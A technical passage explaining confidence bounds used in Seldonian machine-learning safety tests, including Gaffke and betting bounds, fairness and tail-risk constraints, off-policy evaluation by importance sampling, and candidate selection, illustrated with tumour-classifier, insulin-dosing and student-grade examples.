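An older bound, which Norbert Gaffke published in 2005, is easier to compute. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) describes how to compute it by simulation. The algorithm cuts the interval from 0 to 1 at m random points, where m is the number of observed harm scores. This leaves m + 1 pieces. The algorithm multiplies the length of each piece but one by a different observed score, and the length of the remaining piece by the largest possible score. The sum of these products is a weighted average of the observed scores and one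 worst-case score. The algorithm repeats this many times, and the 95th percentile of the sums is the upper bound.

In the tumour example, the 20 misses and the added worst case each give one piece a weight of 1, and the other pieces have a weight of 0. The total length of 21 random pieces out of 1,001 has a 95th percentile of 2.9%, which equals the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Nobody had proved that Gaffke's bound was valid when Phan and colleagues wrote in 2021. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have since proved it. The paper also shows that the interval becomes as narrow as the normal approximation as the sample grows. It finds a randomized test that beats Gaffke's, but this has not yet led to a generally useful narrower interval. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R packages for data with a fixed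 set of possible values, such as ratings from 1 to 5.

The proof of Gaffke's bound considerably weakens the case for quasi-Seldonian tests. In 2019, the practical choice for graded harms was largely between a guaranteed bound that needed too much data and a t-test without a guarantee. Gaffke's bound is now guaranteed for scores with a known range, and its width is close to the t-test's in large samples. It is still wider in small samples, where the t-test is least reliable.

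*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that if the cases have different expected values, the theorem does not cover their average. For an upper bound on risk, it guarantees only that the bound is above the lowest of the separate risks. A hospital that tests exactly 500 tumours from each of two scanners with different miss rates could not rely on the theorem to bound the average miss rate. Drawing 1,000 tumours at random from the combined population would avoid the problem. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound cover the average with either sampling method.

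### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, compute bounds by asking how much money a gambler could have made if the risk had a particular value. To rule out a miss rate of 5%, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each tumour in turn that the classifier will find it. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 1.0316 and each miss multiplies it by 0.4. If the true miss rate is 5%, the expected multiplier is

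0.95 × 1.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1,

so the game is fair. At any higher miss rate the gambler loses on average.

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. So if the miss rate were 5% or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of finishing with $20 or more. After 980 successes and 20 misses, the gambler has about $190,000, so the data rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, and the classifier passes.

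To find the bound itself, the algorithm runs a separate game for each possible risk r. The money after case i is

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ (1 + λᵢ(r − Xᵢ)),

where λᵢ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1/(1 − r). The bet may depend on earlier cases but not on case i or later ones. The bound is the largest r for which the money stays below 1/δ. If D₁ suggested a miss rate of about 2% and the algorithm chose its bets accordingly, the bound would be about 3.3%.

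The guarantee holds for any bets that follow these rules, but poor bets give a wide bound. For a rare harm, to bring the bound down to a tolerance of 0.1%, a gambler who stakes everything on each result being clean needs 2,995 clean results, the same number as the exact bound, but loses everything on a single miss. A gambler who stakes half each time needs about 6,000 clean results but can recover from a miss.

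*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's bound is a special case of this method. Voráček and Orabona show that the bound is looser than the evidence allows because the corresponding bet stays the same throughout, so the gambler may reach the target and then lose the money again. Their method recalculates each bet from the amount still to be won and the number of cases left, and stops betting at the target. This change never widens the interval from Hoeffding's inequality and sometimes narrows it.

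They also propose a new betting rule. In tests on simulated samples, it produced narrower intervals than the earlier betting method, and on yes/no data it came close to the best possible width. The t-test gave a narrower interval in one simulation, but it missed the true value far more often than it should have. Their proof that the width is nearly optimal for large samples covers a version of the rule without the recalculation, and how much the recalculation helps is still an open question.

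Betting also permits early stopping, because the probability that the gambler reaches $20 at any point, not just at the end, is at most 5%. In the tumour example, with misses at a steady 2%, the gambler would reach $20 after about 250 tumours, and the test could stop. Any of the other tests would be invalid if it were stopped as soon as the bound fell below the tolerance. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, another tutorial from the research group, mentions confidence sequences, which also allow early stopping, as a possible way to reuse data after an NSF.

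### Choosing a bound in advance

The table compares the methods on both tumour problems, with δ at 5%. For yes/no data, Gaffke's bound gives the same results as the exact binomial bound.

| Method | Valid for | Bound with 20 misses in 1,000 | Result at τ = 5% | Clean cases needed at τ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | any harm with a known range | 5.9% | NSF | about 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | any harm with a known range | 4.1% | pass | about 8,600 |
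| Betting | any harm with a known range | about 3.3% | pass | about 3,000 or more, depending on the bets |
| Exact binomial | yes/no harms | 2.9% | pass | 2,995 |
| Bootstrap | approximate only | about 2.8% | pass | no meaningful minimum |
| Student's t | approximate only | 2.7% | pass | 2 |

The designer has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Computing several bounds and using the lowest would break the guarantee, because each bound can fail on different datasets. The choice can depend on D₁, which may show, for instance, that the variance is low enough for an empirical Bernstein bound. To use the lower of two bounds computed on D₂, the designer can give each a failure probability of δ/2.

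All these bounds assume that the held-out results come from the candidate itself. When the data come from another policy, importance sampling can make the range of X far larger, and a bound that depends on b may become useless.

### Constraints that combine several rates

Some constraints do not reduce to a single average. Suppose a university predicts which students will earn a grade average above 3.0 and wants the false negative rates of men and women to be close. A false negative is a student who earns such an average although the classifier predicted otherwise. With a tolerance of 5 points, the constraint function is

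g(θ) = |FNR_women − FNR_men| − 0.05.

No individual student's result is an unbiased estimate of this g. The research group's classification algorithm therefore builds U from a confidence interval for each rate, a method that *Advanced Topics* credits to Stephen Giguere. The algorithm parses the user's formula into a tree, with the rates at the bottom and g at the top. It then works upwards from the intervals, finding the lowest and highest values each operation could produce.

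Suppose the held-out data include 10,000 women and 10,000 men who earned an average above 3.0, and the classifier wrongly rejected 5% of the women and 4% of the men. Each of these two error rates has an interval with two ends, so the algorithm can give each end a failure probability of δ/4, or 1.25%. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of √(ln 80/20,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

| Step | Lower end | Upper end |
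|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, women | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| False negative rate, men | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Women minus men | −2 points | 4 points |
| Absolute value | 0 points | 4 points |
| Minus the tolerance of 5 points | −5 points | −1 point |

The algorithm finds the largest possible difference by subtracting the lowest rate for men from the highest rate for women, and the smallest by subtracting the highest rate for men from the lowest rate for women. Taking the absolute value leaves no negative values in this range. The upper end of the range in the last row is U, and the classifier passes because U is below zero.

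Interval arithmetic works for any formula, but its bound can be looser than the data require. It assumes that both rates could be at their worst ends at once, which is less likely than either one alone. The algorithm could instead pair each woman with a man and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the 10,000 differences, which have a range of 2. This gives an upper bound of about 3.4 points on the gap, instead of 4. With a tolerance of 3.5 points, the algorithm would accept the classifier using the paired differences but reject it using interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic is also loose when the same variable appears twice in a formula, because it lets each appearance take a different value from the interval.

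A ratio can be bounded the same way. A common fairness rule requires one group's rate of favourable predictions to be at least 80% of another's. Suppose 40% of 10,000 women and 45% of 10,000 men receive a favourable prediction. If the concern is that women are at a disadvantage, only the lower bound for women and the upper bound for men matter, so each can have a failure probability of δ/2. These bounds are 38.6% and 46.4%, so the ratio is at least 0.83. If g is 0.8 minus the ratio, its upper bound U is about −0.03, and the classifier passes.

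Different parts of a formula can use different bounds. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) bounds the risk among the patients that a rule selects. This risk is a ratio whose denominator is the share of patients selected. The method combines an empirical Bernstein upper bound on the numerator with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the denominator, each at δ/2. If the rule selects very few patients, the lower bound on the denominator approaches zero and the upper bound on the risk becomes very large.

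### Tail risk

Average harm can be low even when a few cases are severe. One remedy is to limit how often the harm exceeds a threshold, for example by requiring that at most 1% of patients have a severity score above 0.8. Whether a patient's score exceeds 0.8 is a yes/no harm, so the exact binomial bound applies.

Such a limit doesn't account for the severity of harm beyond the threshold. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. *Advanced Topics* lists confidence intervals for CVaR among possible extensions of the Seldonian framework. Two of the methods above already yield valid intervals for CVaR.

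The first uses the worst-case distribution from Anderson's bound. Suppose 1,000 patients have severity scores between 0 and 1. The 100 highest scores are all above 0.2 and average 0.35, and the 61 highest average 0.42. In the worst-case distribution, 3.9% of outcomes have the maximum score of 1, so the worst 10% consist of these and the top 6.1% of the observed scores. Their average is

0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.42 ≈ 0.65,

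which is the upper bound on CVaR.

The second method turns CVaR into an ordinary average. For any threshold c, the CVaR of the worst fraction q of cases is at most

c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / q.

The algorithm can choose c using D₁ and then apply any bound on the mean to the excess over c. With c = 0.2, the average excess in the example is 0.015. If the excess has a standard deviation of 0.065, the empirical Bernstein bound on its average is about 0.027. Dividing by 0.1 and adding 0.2 gives an upper bound on CVaR of about 0.47, much closer to the observed 0.35.

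In both methods, bounding CVaR takes more data than bounding the mean because only a fraction q of the cases falls in the tail. Dividing by q makes a given margin 10 times as wide for the worst 10% and 100 times as wide for the worst 1%. In the method that uses the worst-case distribution, the bound for the worst 1% stays at the maximum score until the sample exceeds about 15,000 patients.

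## How the risk of an untried policy is bounded from old data

The safety test is supposed to come before a new policy is tried on patients, so the held-out data come from the policy now in use. The algorithm has to estimate from these data how much harm the new policy would cause, which is called off-policy evaluation. A hospital can run a new tumour classifier on old scans because the classifier's answer does not change whether a tumour was malignant, but a policy affects what happens to the patient. If a patient received 8 units of insulin, the record contains the outcome of that dose but not what would have happened with 6.

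### Reweighting recorded histories

A history h is the record of one run of decisions, such as one patient's day. It contains a situation s₁, an action a₁, the next situation s₂, and so on up to step T. Under a policy π, its probability is

Pr(h | π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T).

The factors written p describe the patient's body and the rest of the world. Nobody knows them, but they are the same whichever policy chooses the actions. Dividing the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one cancels them and leaves the weight

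w(h) = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ).

Importance sampling multiplies the score R(h) of each recorded history by this weight. The score can measure harm or anything else the user cares about. The expected value of the result, over histories from the old policy, is

Σ_h Pr(h | π_old) · w(h) · R(h) = Σ_h Pr(h | π_new) · R(h),

which is the expected score under the new policy. Each weighted score is therefore an unbiased estimate, and the safety test can use it like any other.

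Suppose a clinic's current policy randomly gives 80% of patients a low dose and 20% a high dose. A new policy would give 40% the low dose and 60% the high dose. Low blood sugar follows 5% of low doses and 10% of high doses. The calculation below assumes 1,000 records that match these rates exactly.

| Dose | Records | Weight | Cases of low blood sugar | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
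| High | 200 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 60 | 80 |

The current policy's rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The estimate for the new policy is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, which matches the direct calculation, 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10%. Estimates from real samples would scatter around 8%, and they would vary more than estimates from 1,000 patients treated under the new policy, because most of the estimate depends on the 200 patients who received the high dose.

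The calculation requires the old policy's probability for every action it took. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial H* asks users to supply that probability with each recorded action. It also notes that such an algorithm can improve on past policies but cannot create an application's first policy. A clinic whose doctors choose doses by judgement has no recorded probabilities and would have to estimate them. The bounds below do not cover the error this adds.

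If the harm is a sum over steps, such as the number of low readings in a day, the weights can be smaller. An action cannot affect earlier readings, so the algorithm can weight each reading by the product of only the ratios up to that step. The toolkit offers this variant, called per-decision importance sampling, as well as ordinary importance sampling.

### Actions the old policy never took

The estimate is unbiased only if, in each state, the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. Formally, this support condition requires π_old(a|s) > 0 wherever π_new(a|s) > 0.

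Suppose the clinic has only ever given the low dose. Every record then has a weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4, and the estimated harm rate for the new policy is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. The true rate is still 8%. The missing 6 percentage points are the harm from high doses, which never appear in the data. No amount of data from the same policy would correct the estimate.

When the score cannot be negative, leaving out some histories can only make the expected estimate too low. That is dangerous if the score measures harm but safe if it measures the absence of harm. With a score of 1 for each patient who avoided low blood sugar, the clinic's estimate would be 0.4 × 95%, or 38%, when the true figure is 92%. The policy would appear to harm 62% of patients and would fail the test.

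### Why long histories defeat the ordinary bounds

With a single decision, the largest weight in the clinic's data was 3. With many decisions, the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Weighting then turns a harm between 0 and 1 into one that can range from 0 to about a million. With 1,000 histories and δ at 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 40,000, even though the risk itself cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take more than 600 trillion histories.

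The bound is wide because the data contain little evidence about the new policy. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. On average, only one history in 1,048,576 matches the new policy's choices, and all the others have a weight of zero. A dataset of 1,000 histories has about a 99.9% chance of containing no match. Without a match, every weighted harm score is zero, even if the new policy would harm every patient. The upper bound from Student's t-test would then be zero, and the algorithm would accept the policy.

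### Scoring the absence of harm

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a bound that does not depend on the largest possible weight. They were concerned with reward, scaled so that each history's total lies between 0 and 1, and they wanted a lower bound on its expected value. A user can apply their method to risk by giving each history a score of 1 minus its harm. If L is a lower bound on the expected score under the new policy, then 1 − L is an upper bound on its risk, and the policy passes if

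1 − L ≤ τ.

The method replaces every weighted score X above some threshold c with c itself:

Y = min(X, c).

This can only lower the average, so a valid lower bound on the expected value of Y also holds for the expected value of X. The same step would invalidate an upper bound on harm, because it would remove the rare, heavily weighted histories that show the new policy is harmful.

Since Y lies between 0 and c, the algorithm can compute L by subtracting the empirical Bernstein margin for a range of c from the average truncated score. Raising c can raise the average but also widens the margin, so an intermediate value gives the highest L. The proof requires c to be fixed without using the data in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the histories and compute L from the rest. Their full theorem also allows a different threshold for each history, which is useful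 when the data come from several old policies.

One comparison of the bounds used mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The data consisted of 100,000 histories of up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted score was over a billion, but the largest in the data was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound on the expected score |
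|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein without truncation | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The score cannot be negative, so the last two bounds contain no information. Anderson's lower bound remains usable because it depends on the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one, but it requires all the histories to come from a single old policy.

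The best threshold was about 100. Even with truncation, the bound was still 3.7 points below the average after 100,000 histories. If the score had measured the absence of harm, that gap would have taken up most of a 5% tolerance.

Scoring the absence of harm also requires more data when the weights are small. In the clinic's one-dose problem, suppose the tolerance is 10% and the new policy's true risk is 8%. With δ at 5% and a sample with typical averages and variances, the empirical Bernstein bound falls to 10% after about 2,100 patients if they are treated under the new policy itself. With records from the old policy, it takes about 5,700 patients if the score is harm and about 20,300 if the score is its absence. Most patients are unharmed, so when absence is scored, nearly every record contributes its weight of 0.5 or 3, and the average fluctuates with the mix of doses. Bounding the harm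 directly is better when the user knows that no weight can exceed a small number and that the support condition holds.

### A test on web advertising

The same paper includes a more practical problem, which uses a simulator trained on records from a Fortune 50 company's website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, using 31 features of the visitor, and was scored by the number of clicks. The current policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a proposed one averaged about 0.086.

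With 2 million histories from the current policy, the truncated bound showed with 95% confidence that the proposed policy would earn at least 0.077 clicks, a slight improvement. With 5 million, this lower bound rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million histories.

Thomas and colleagues present the further 3 million histories as a response to the first result, whose small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of a change. A company that kept collecting data until the bound was high enough would have to account for the repeated tests.

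### High-confidence policy improvement

The evaluation method can only evaluate a policy that someone else has proposed. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds it into a learning algorithm that also finds the policy. The user supplies δ, a minimum acceptable expected score, and histories labelled with the policies that produced them. The algorithm uses a fifth of the histories to pick a candidate and the rest to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected score. It then applies the usual safety test, with g equal to the minimum minus the candidate's expected score, and returns No Solution Found (NSF) if the candidate fails.

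The user can choose among three lower bounds. The truncated bound makes the algorithm "safe", which its designers later called Seldonian. Either Student's t-test or a bootstrap that draws 2,000 resamples and corrects for skew makes it "semi-safe", or quasi-Seldonian.

Thomas and colleagues tested all three methods on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted scores. In 100,000 trials at each sample size, the truncated bound was never wrong. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew.

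The t-test handles rare harms poorly but is usually cautious here, because it now gives a lower bound instead of an upper one. A small sample from such a distribution usually misses the few very large values, so its average is usually too low. That error is on the safe side for a lower bound on a good outcome, but it lets bad policies pass when the bound is an upper bound on harm. The paper itself warns that the t-test's caution here is not guaranteed.

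To pick the candidate, the algorithm looks for a policy that should score well and pass the test. It predicts scores with weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of histories. This gives a steadier but biased estimate, so the algorithm uses it to rank policies and never to test them. When data are scarce, the algorithm can also restrict its search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one:

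π_mixed(a|s) = α π_new(a|s) + (1 − α) π_initial(a|s).

Mixing is meant to avoid candidates that only look good by chance, but it also keeps the weights small. Suppose the initial policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. A mixture with α at 10% takes the first action 55% of the time. Its largest ratio is 1.1, so its largest possible weight is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, compared with about a million for the new policy alone. However, the mixture can improve only a little on the initial policy.

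On mountain car, the minimum performance was set to the initial policy's estimated performance, and δ was 5%. With the truncated bound, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 histories. It could improve the policy with 900, or with 400 if it used mixtures. With 5,000 histories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The bootstrap needed the least data, and in the incremental experiments it allowed improvements after as few as 50 histories.

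### Repeated improvement

The incremental version, Daedalus, repeats the procedure. It keeps a list of policies that have passed, runs the one it predicts to be best, and collects a fixed number of new histories. It adds a fifth of them to the training data and the rest to the test data, then looks for a new candidate. After a candidate joins the list, Daedalus discards the old test data, because they influenced which policy runs next and therefore which candidates follow.

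The guarantee applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the probability of accepting at least one unacceptable policy can be as high as kδ. (The paper prints 2δ, which must be a misprint.)

Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant for practical use, Daedalus2, which keeps all the test data and also uses them to help choose later candidates. After the first change of policy, the test data are no longer independent of the candidate, so the proof no longer applies. They expected the resulting error to be small compared with the slack in the truncated bound. The error rates they measured were zero on a small grid problem and a simulated advertising problem, and below 0.6% on mountain car, where 5% was allowed.

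These results are encouraging but test the guarantee only weakly, because the initial policies left plenty of room for improvement and accepting a candidate that really is better is never an error. Starting from an optimal policy would be a harder test.

Collecting data in stages also improved the final policies. On mountain car, with 200 histories and either of the approximate bounds, the one-off algorithm reached an average score of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. After each improvement, the new histories come from a policy closer to the next candidate, so the weights are closer to 1 and the bounds are tighter.

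### Testing a fixed list of policies

The 2015 algorithm treats the minimum performance as a known number. In practice the user often wants to require that the new policy be no worse than the old one, whose expected score is also uncertain. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 allows for this. The user defines a second score r′, separate from reward, that is lower when a history contains more harm. For example, r′ can be −1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. The constraint function is

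g(θ) = E[r′ | old policy] − E[r′ | θ],

which is the increase in expected harm under the new policy.

The user also supplies l candidates in advance, and the algorithm works through four steps:

1. It computes an upper bound on the old policy's expected r′ from the recorded scores.
2. It computes a lower bound on each candidate's expected r′ from the weighted scores.
3. It discards every candidate whose lower bound is below the old policy's upper bound, and returns NSF if none is left.
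4. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward.

There are l + 1 bounds, so each may fail with probability δ/(l + 1). All are t-test bounds, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. With several constraints, the algorithm repeats the first three steps for each.

Each candidate is a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. In the insulin experiment, a policy is a pair of settings in a dosing formula, and the old system drew a new pair at random each day. The weight of a day's history is the candidate's probability density for that day's settings divided by the old system's density. Each day has one ratio, regardless of the number of doses, so the weights do not grow with the number of steps. The method works only if the old system varied its settings in a known way, and a candidate can use only settings within the range the old system tried.

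The algorithm reduces the noise further by dropping days with settings the candidate would never choose and rescaling the weights of the rest. Suppose the old system draws settings uniformly from a range, and a candidate draws them uniformly from a quarter of that range. Ordinary weights would be 4 for days inside the quarter and 0 for all other days. The algorithm drops the days with weight 0 and multiplies the remaining weights by 1/4, the old system's probability of choosing settings in the quarter. Each remaining day then has a weight of 1, so the estimate is the average outcome on those days.

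The choice of r′ creates a problem that the 2015 method avoided. Because r′ is negative when harm occurs, the weighted scores have a long lower tail, and a sample that misses the worst histories makes a candidate look too good. If no recorded history contains the harm, all the bounds are zero, and the algorithm as printed accepts every candidate for which it has data. Adding 1 to every score would leave g unchanged and make the long tail an upper one. It would not help when no harm is recorded and every weight is 1, because the values in the t-test would still be identical. The insulin experiment was much less exposed to this problem, since its score fell a little with every minute below the target blood sugar.

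### Bounding the difference directly

Comparing two separate bounds wastes data when the old and new policies mostly agree. In *CSPI-MT*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) developed a more efficient test for a common special case: policies that make one yes-or-no decision per person by comparing a score with a cutoff. If a clinic now treats everyone with a risk score of at least 60 and considers lowering the cutoff to 55, the change affects only people with scores between 55 and 60. Everyone else contributes zero to the difference between the policies, so their outcomes add no noise to the estimate.

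The method also uses a model that predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and it applies the weight only to the prediction error. Suppose half the patients receive treatment at random, and the model gives a patient a 90% chance of a good outcome with treatment. Under ordinary importance sampling, the patient counts as 2 if treated with a good result, and as 0 otherwise. With the model, the patient counts as

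0.9 + 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.1

if treated with a good result, and as 0.9 if untreated. The expected value is the same, but the estimates for most patients are much closer together. When the treatment probabilities are known, as in a properly recorded randomized experiment, a poor model makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

The 2015 theorem covers only non-negative values, but a treated patient with a bad result counts as −0.9. Cho and colleagues therefore use a normal approximation. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, so the method would be quasi-Seldonian.

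The algorithm can also test several cutoffs on the same data without widening the bounds as much as dividing δ by the number of cutoffs would. Cutoffs of 55 and 56 treat almost the same people, so a sample that causes an error in one test tends to cause an error in the other. The algorithm estimates how strongly the errors are correlated, simulates normal errors with the same correlations, and widens the bounds only as much as the simulation shows is necessary.

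The researchers compared their tests with the 2015 method on artificial data and on data from a French experiment on job-search counselling with 33,797 unemployed people. In the French data, the score was a person's age. With an allowed error rate of 5%, their tests found an improvement more than twice as often as the 2015 method did with a t-test on two artificial problems, and about 50% more often on the French data. The larger gain on the artificial problems is probably due in part to the outcome model, which the researchers gave the correct form there.

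They also report that the version of the 2015 method with a finite-sample guarantee found no improvement. This result deserves less weight, because they ran that version with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the truncated bound that the 2015 papers introduced to replace it.

A third artificial problem was a harder test than the Daedalus experiments. The existing policy was already the best available, so any change was an error. Simply choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was wrong more than 80% of the time. All the safety tests, including the approximate ones, stayed within the allowed error rate.

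### Environments not seen in training

All these methods assume that the new policy will face the same environment as the old one. In the insulin experiment, the data and the guarantee cover only one simulated patient, and a policy that passes for that patient may be unacceptable for another. Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that trains in some environments and then faces others drawn from the same distribution. Their algorithms give probabilistic guarantees for these new environments, under several definitions of safety.

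The number of independent cases is then the number of environments, not histories. A clinic with 1,000 days of data from each of 20 patients has only 20 independent cases from which to judge how a policy will affect a new patient. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the policy would be unacceptable for at most 5% of patients. Even if more days of data let it determine without error whether the policy suits each patient, the exact binomial bound would still require at least 59 randomly chosen patients, with the policy acceptable for all of them.

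## How the candidate is chosen and what the test costs

How an algorithm picks its candidate does not affect the guarantee, but it largely determines the algorithm's usefulness. If the search is too lax, its candidates fail the safety test and the user keeps getting No Solution Found (NSF), while a search that is too conservative produces candidates that pass but predict badly or earn little reward. The data is also split between the search and the test, so using more for one leaves less for the other.

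### Predicting the result of the test

Candidate selection looks for the solution with the best objective score on D₁ among those it predicts will pass the test on D₂. In the general-purpose algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the candidate is

θ_c = arg max f̂(θ, D₁), subject to ḡ₁(θ) + 2t · s₁(θ)/√|D₂| ≤ 0.

Here f̂ is the estimated objective, and ḡ₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the estimates of g from D₁. |D₂| is the number of points in D₂, and t is the Student's t value that the safety test will use. The safety test applies the same formula to D₂ without the factor of 2.

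Many search methods can only maximize a single score, so the algorithm builds the constraint into the score. In the sample code in UMass' *Candidate Selection*, a solution that should pass keeps its ordinary score. Any other solution gets

−100,000 − Σᵢ max(0, Ûᵢ),

where Ûᵢ is the predicted upper bound for constraint i. The constant puts these solutions below all those that should pass. The sum lowers the score further as the predicted bounds rise above zero, which steers the search back towards solutions that should pass. With a flat penalty of −100,000, all failing solutions would score the same, and the search would have no direction to follow.

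The regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues minimize the mean squared error, so their penalty is a large positive number. If no prediction error can exceed b, the mean squared error cannot exceed b². A solution expected to fail the test therefore scores b² plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the tolerance. Chittepu and colleagues also separate the objective from the constraint when training language models, using helpfulness as the objective and harmlessness as the constraint.

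### The doubled margin

With 1,000 malignant tumours in the hospital's D₂, and τ and δ both at 5%, the t-test accepts up to 39 misses, or 3.9%. If the search aimed for exactly 3.9%, a candidate with that true miss rate would pass only about half the time, because the number of misses in D₂ varies by chance. The doubled margin limits the candidate's miss rate on D₁ to about 3.2%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 3.2% passes about 90% of the time.

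The candidate's true rate is also usually higher than its rate on D₁, the data used to choose it. Suppose D₁ contains 250 malignant tumours, and the search considers 100 classifiers that each have a true miss rate of 5.5% and make errors independently. On average, about 11 will miss 3.9% or less of the tumours in D₁, but only about 3 will satisfy the doubled margin. If the search picks one of those 3, the test will reject it about 99% of the time. The hospital then gets NSF, even if the search also considered an acceptable classifier that would have passed. Thomas and colleagues deliberately overestimate the margin for this reason.

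The factor of 2 is a rule of thumb that does not depend on the size of D₁ or on how many solutions the search considers. In the regression algorithms, the prediction assumes that the test will have |D₂| estimates of g, but the test pairs people from two groups, so it has at most half that many. With two equal groups, the test's actual margin is √2 times the predicted margin before doubling, so the doubled margin is only about 41% wider than the actual one. If one group makes up less than a quarter of D₂, even the doubled margin is too narrow.

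A wide predicted margin rules out acceptable solutions that score better on the objective, though this loss shrinks as D₂ grows. Thomas and colleagues note that with a lot of data their regression algorithms tend to return solutions just inside the tolerance, so a user who wants less harm than the tolerance allows has to include harm in the objective as well.

### Dividing the data

The regression algorithms put 20% of the data in D₁ and 80% in D₂. UMass Amherst's tutorial code and an example on Seldonian ML, the Seldonian Toolkit's website, both use 40% and 60%. The tutorial describes its split as arbitrary and the best split as an open question.

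Giving the search a larger share of the data leads to better candidates but loosens the test's bounds. Moving from 20% for the search and 80% for the test to a 40/60 split makes the t-test's margin about 15% wider, but it reduces the standard error of the averages used in the search by about 29%. Compared with a test on the whole dataset, the margin is about 12% wider with 80% of the data and 29% wider with 60%.

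How large D₁ needs to be depends on the kind of solution being fitted. A straight line has only two numbers to fit, so a small D₁ may be enough. A flexible model fitted to the same data can pick up chance patterns that do not recur in D₂, and it will then often fail the test.

A small D₁ worked best in one direct comparison. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, tried three splits on simulated data with 2,500 candidate policies. With a quarter of the data in D₁, 51% of runs produced a policy that passed the test. That fell to 40% with half the data and 21% with three quarters. But the search only had to choose from a fixed list, and an algorithm that has to fit a model may need a larger share.

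### How often an acceptable solution fails

The test sometimes rejects acceptable candidates, more often when their risk is close to the tolerance. The table gives the approximate number of held-out tumours at which a t-test would accept a classifier half the time and 90% of the time, with τ and δ both at 5%.

| True miss rate | Accepted half the time | Accepted 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 620 |
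| 4% | 1,040 | 3,300 |
| 4.5% | 4,650 | 14,700 |

A candidate whose true risk is half as far below the tolerance needs roughly four to five times as much data to pass the test equally often. With 1,000 held-out tumours, the hospital would accept a classifier with a true miss rate of 3% about 96% of the time, but one with a rate of 4.5% only about 20% of the time. The search can therefore lower the NSF rate by choosing a candidate well below the tolerance, though this usually worsens the objective score.

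How much harm an NSF does depends on the solution that stays in use. Rejecting a classifier that misses 4.5% of malignant tumours changes little if the hospital's current classifier misses 5%, but if the current one misses 15%, the rejection leaves patients with a much more harmful classifier, even though the algorithm has kept its guarantee.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on data from Brazilian students, using nine entrance-exam scores to predict each student's average grade for the first three semesters. They set a tolerance of 0.05 points on the gap between the mean errors for men and women, and set δ to 5%. For each algorithm, they left out one student at a time, trained on all the others, and predicted the left-out student's average.

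The gap between men and women was 0.28 points with least squares and 0.27 with both a neural network and a random forest. The gap was 0.03 with the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, well within the tolerance, as expected from a search that leaves a margin. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had a slightly higher mean squared error than the standard algorithms.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned NSF, so this dataset was clearly large enough for the request. But the 43,303 runs give little evidence about the failure rate, because any two of the training sets differ by only one student. If the dataset as a whole had been misleading, nearly all the runs would have failed.

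The classification experiment, with its 250 randomly drawn training sets at each sample size, is a better check on the failure rate. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. The researchers judged each classifier on a larger set of other students. They set δ at 5% and repeated the experiment with five definitions of fairness:

| Definition | Rates compared between men and women | Requirement |
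|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | positive predictions | ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | positive predictions | tolerance of 0.15 |
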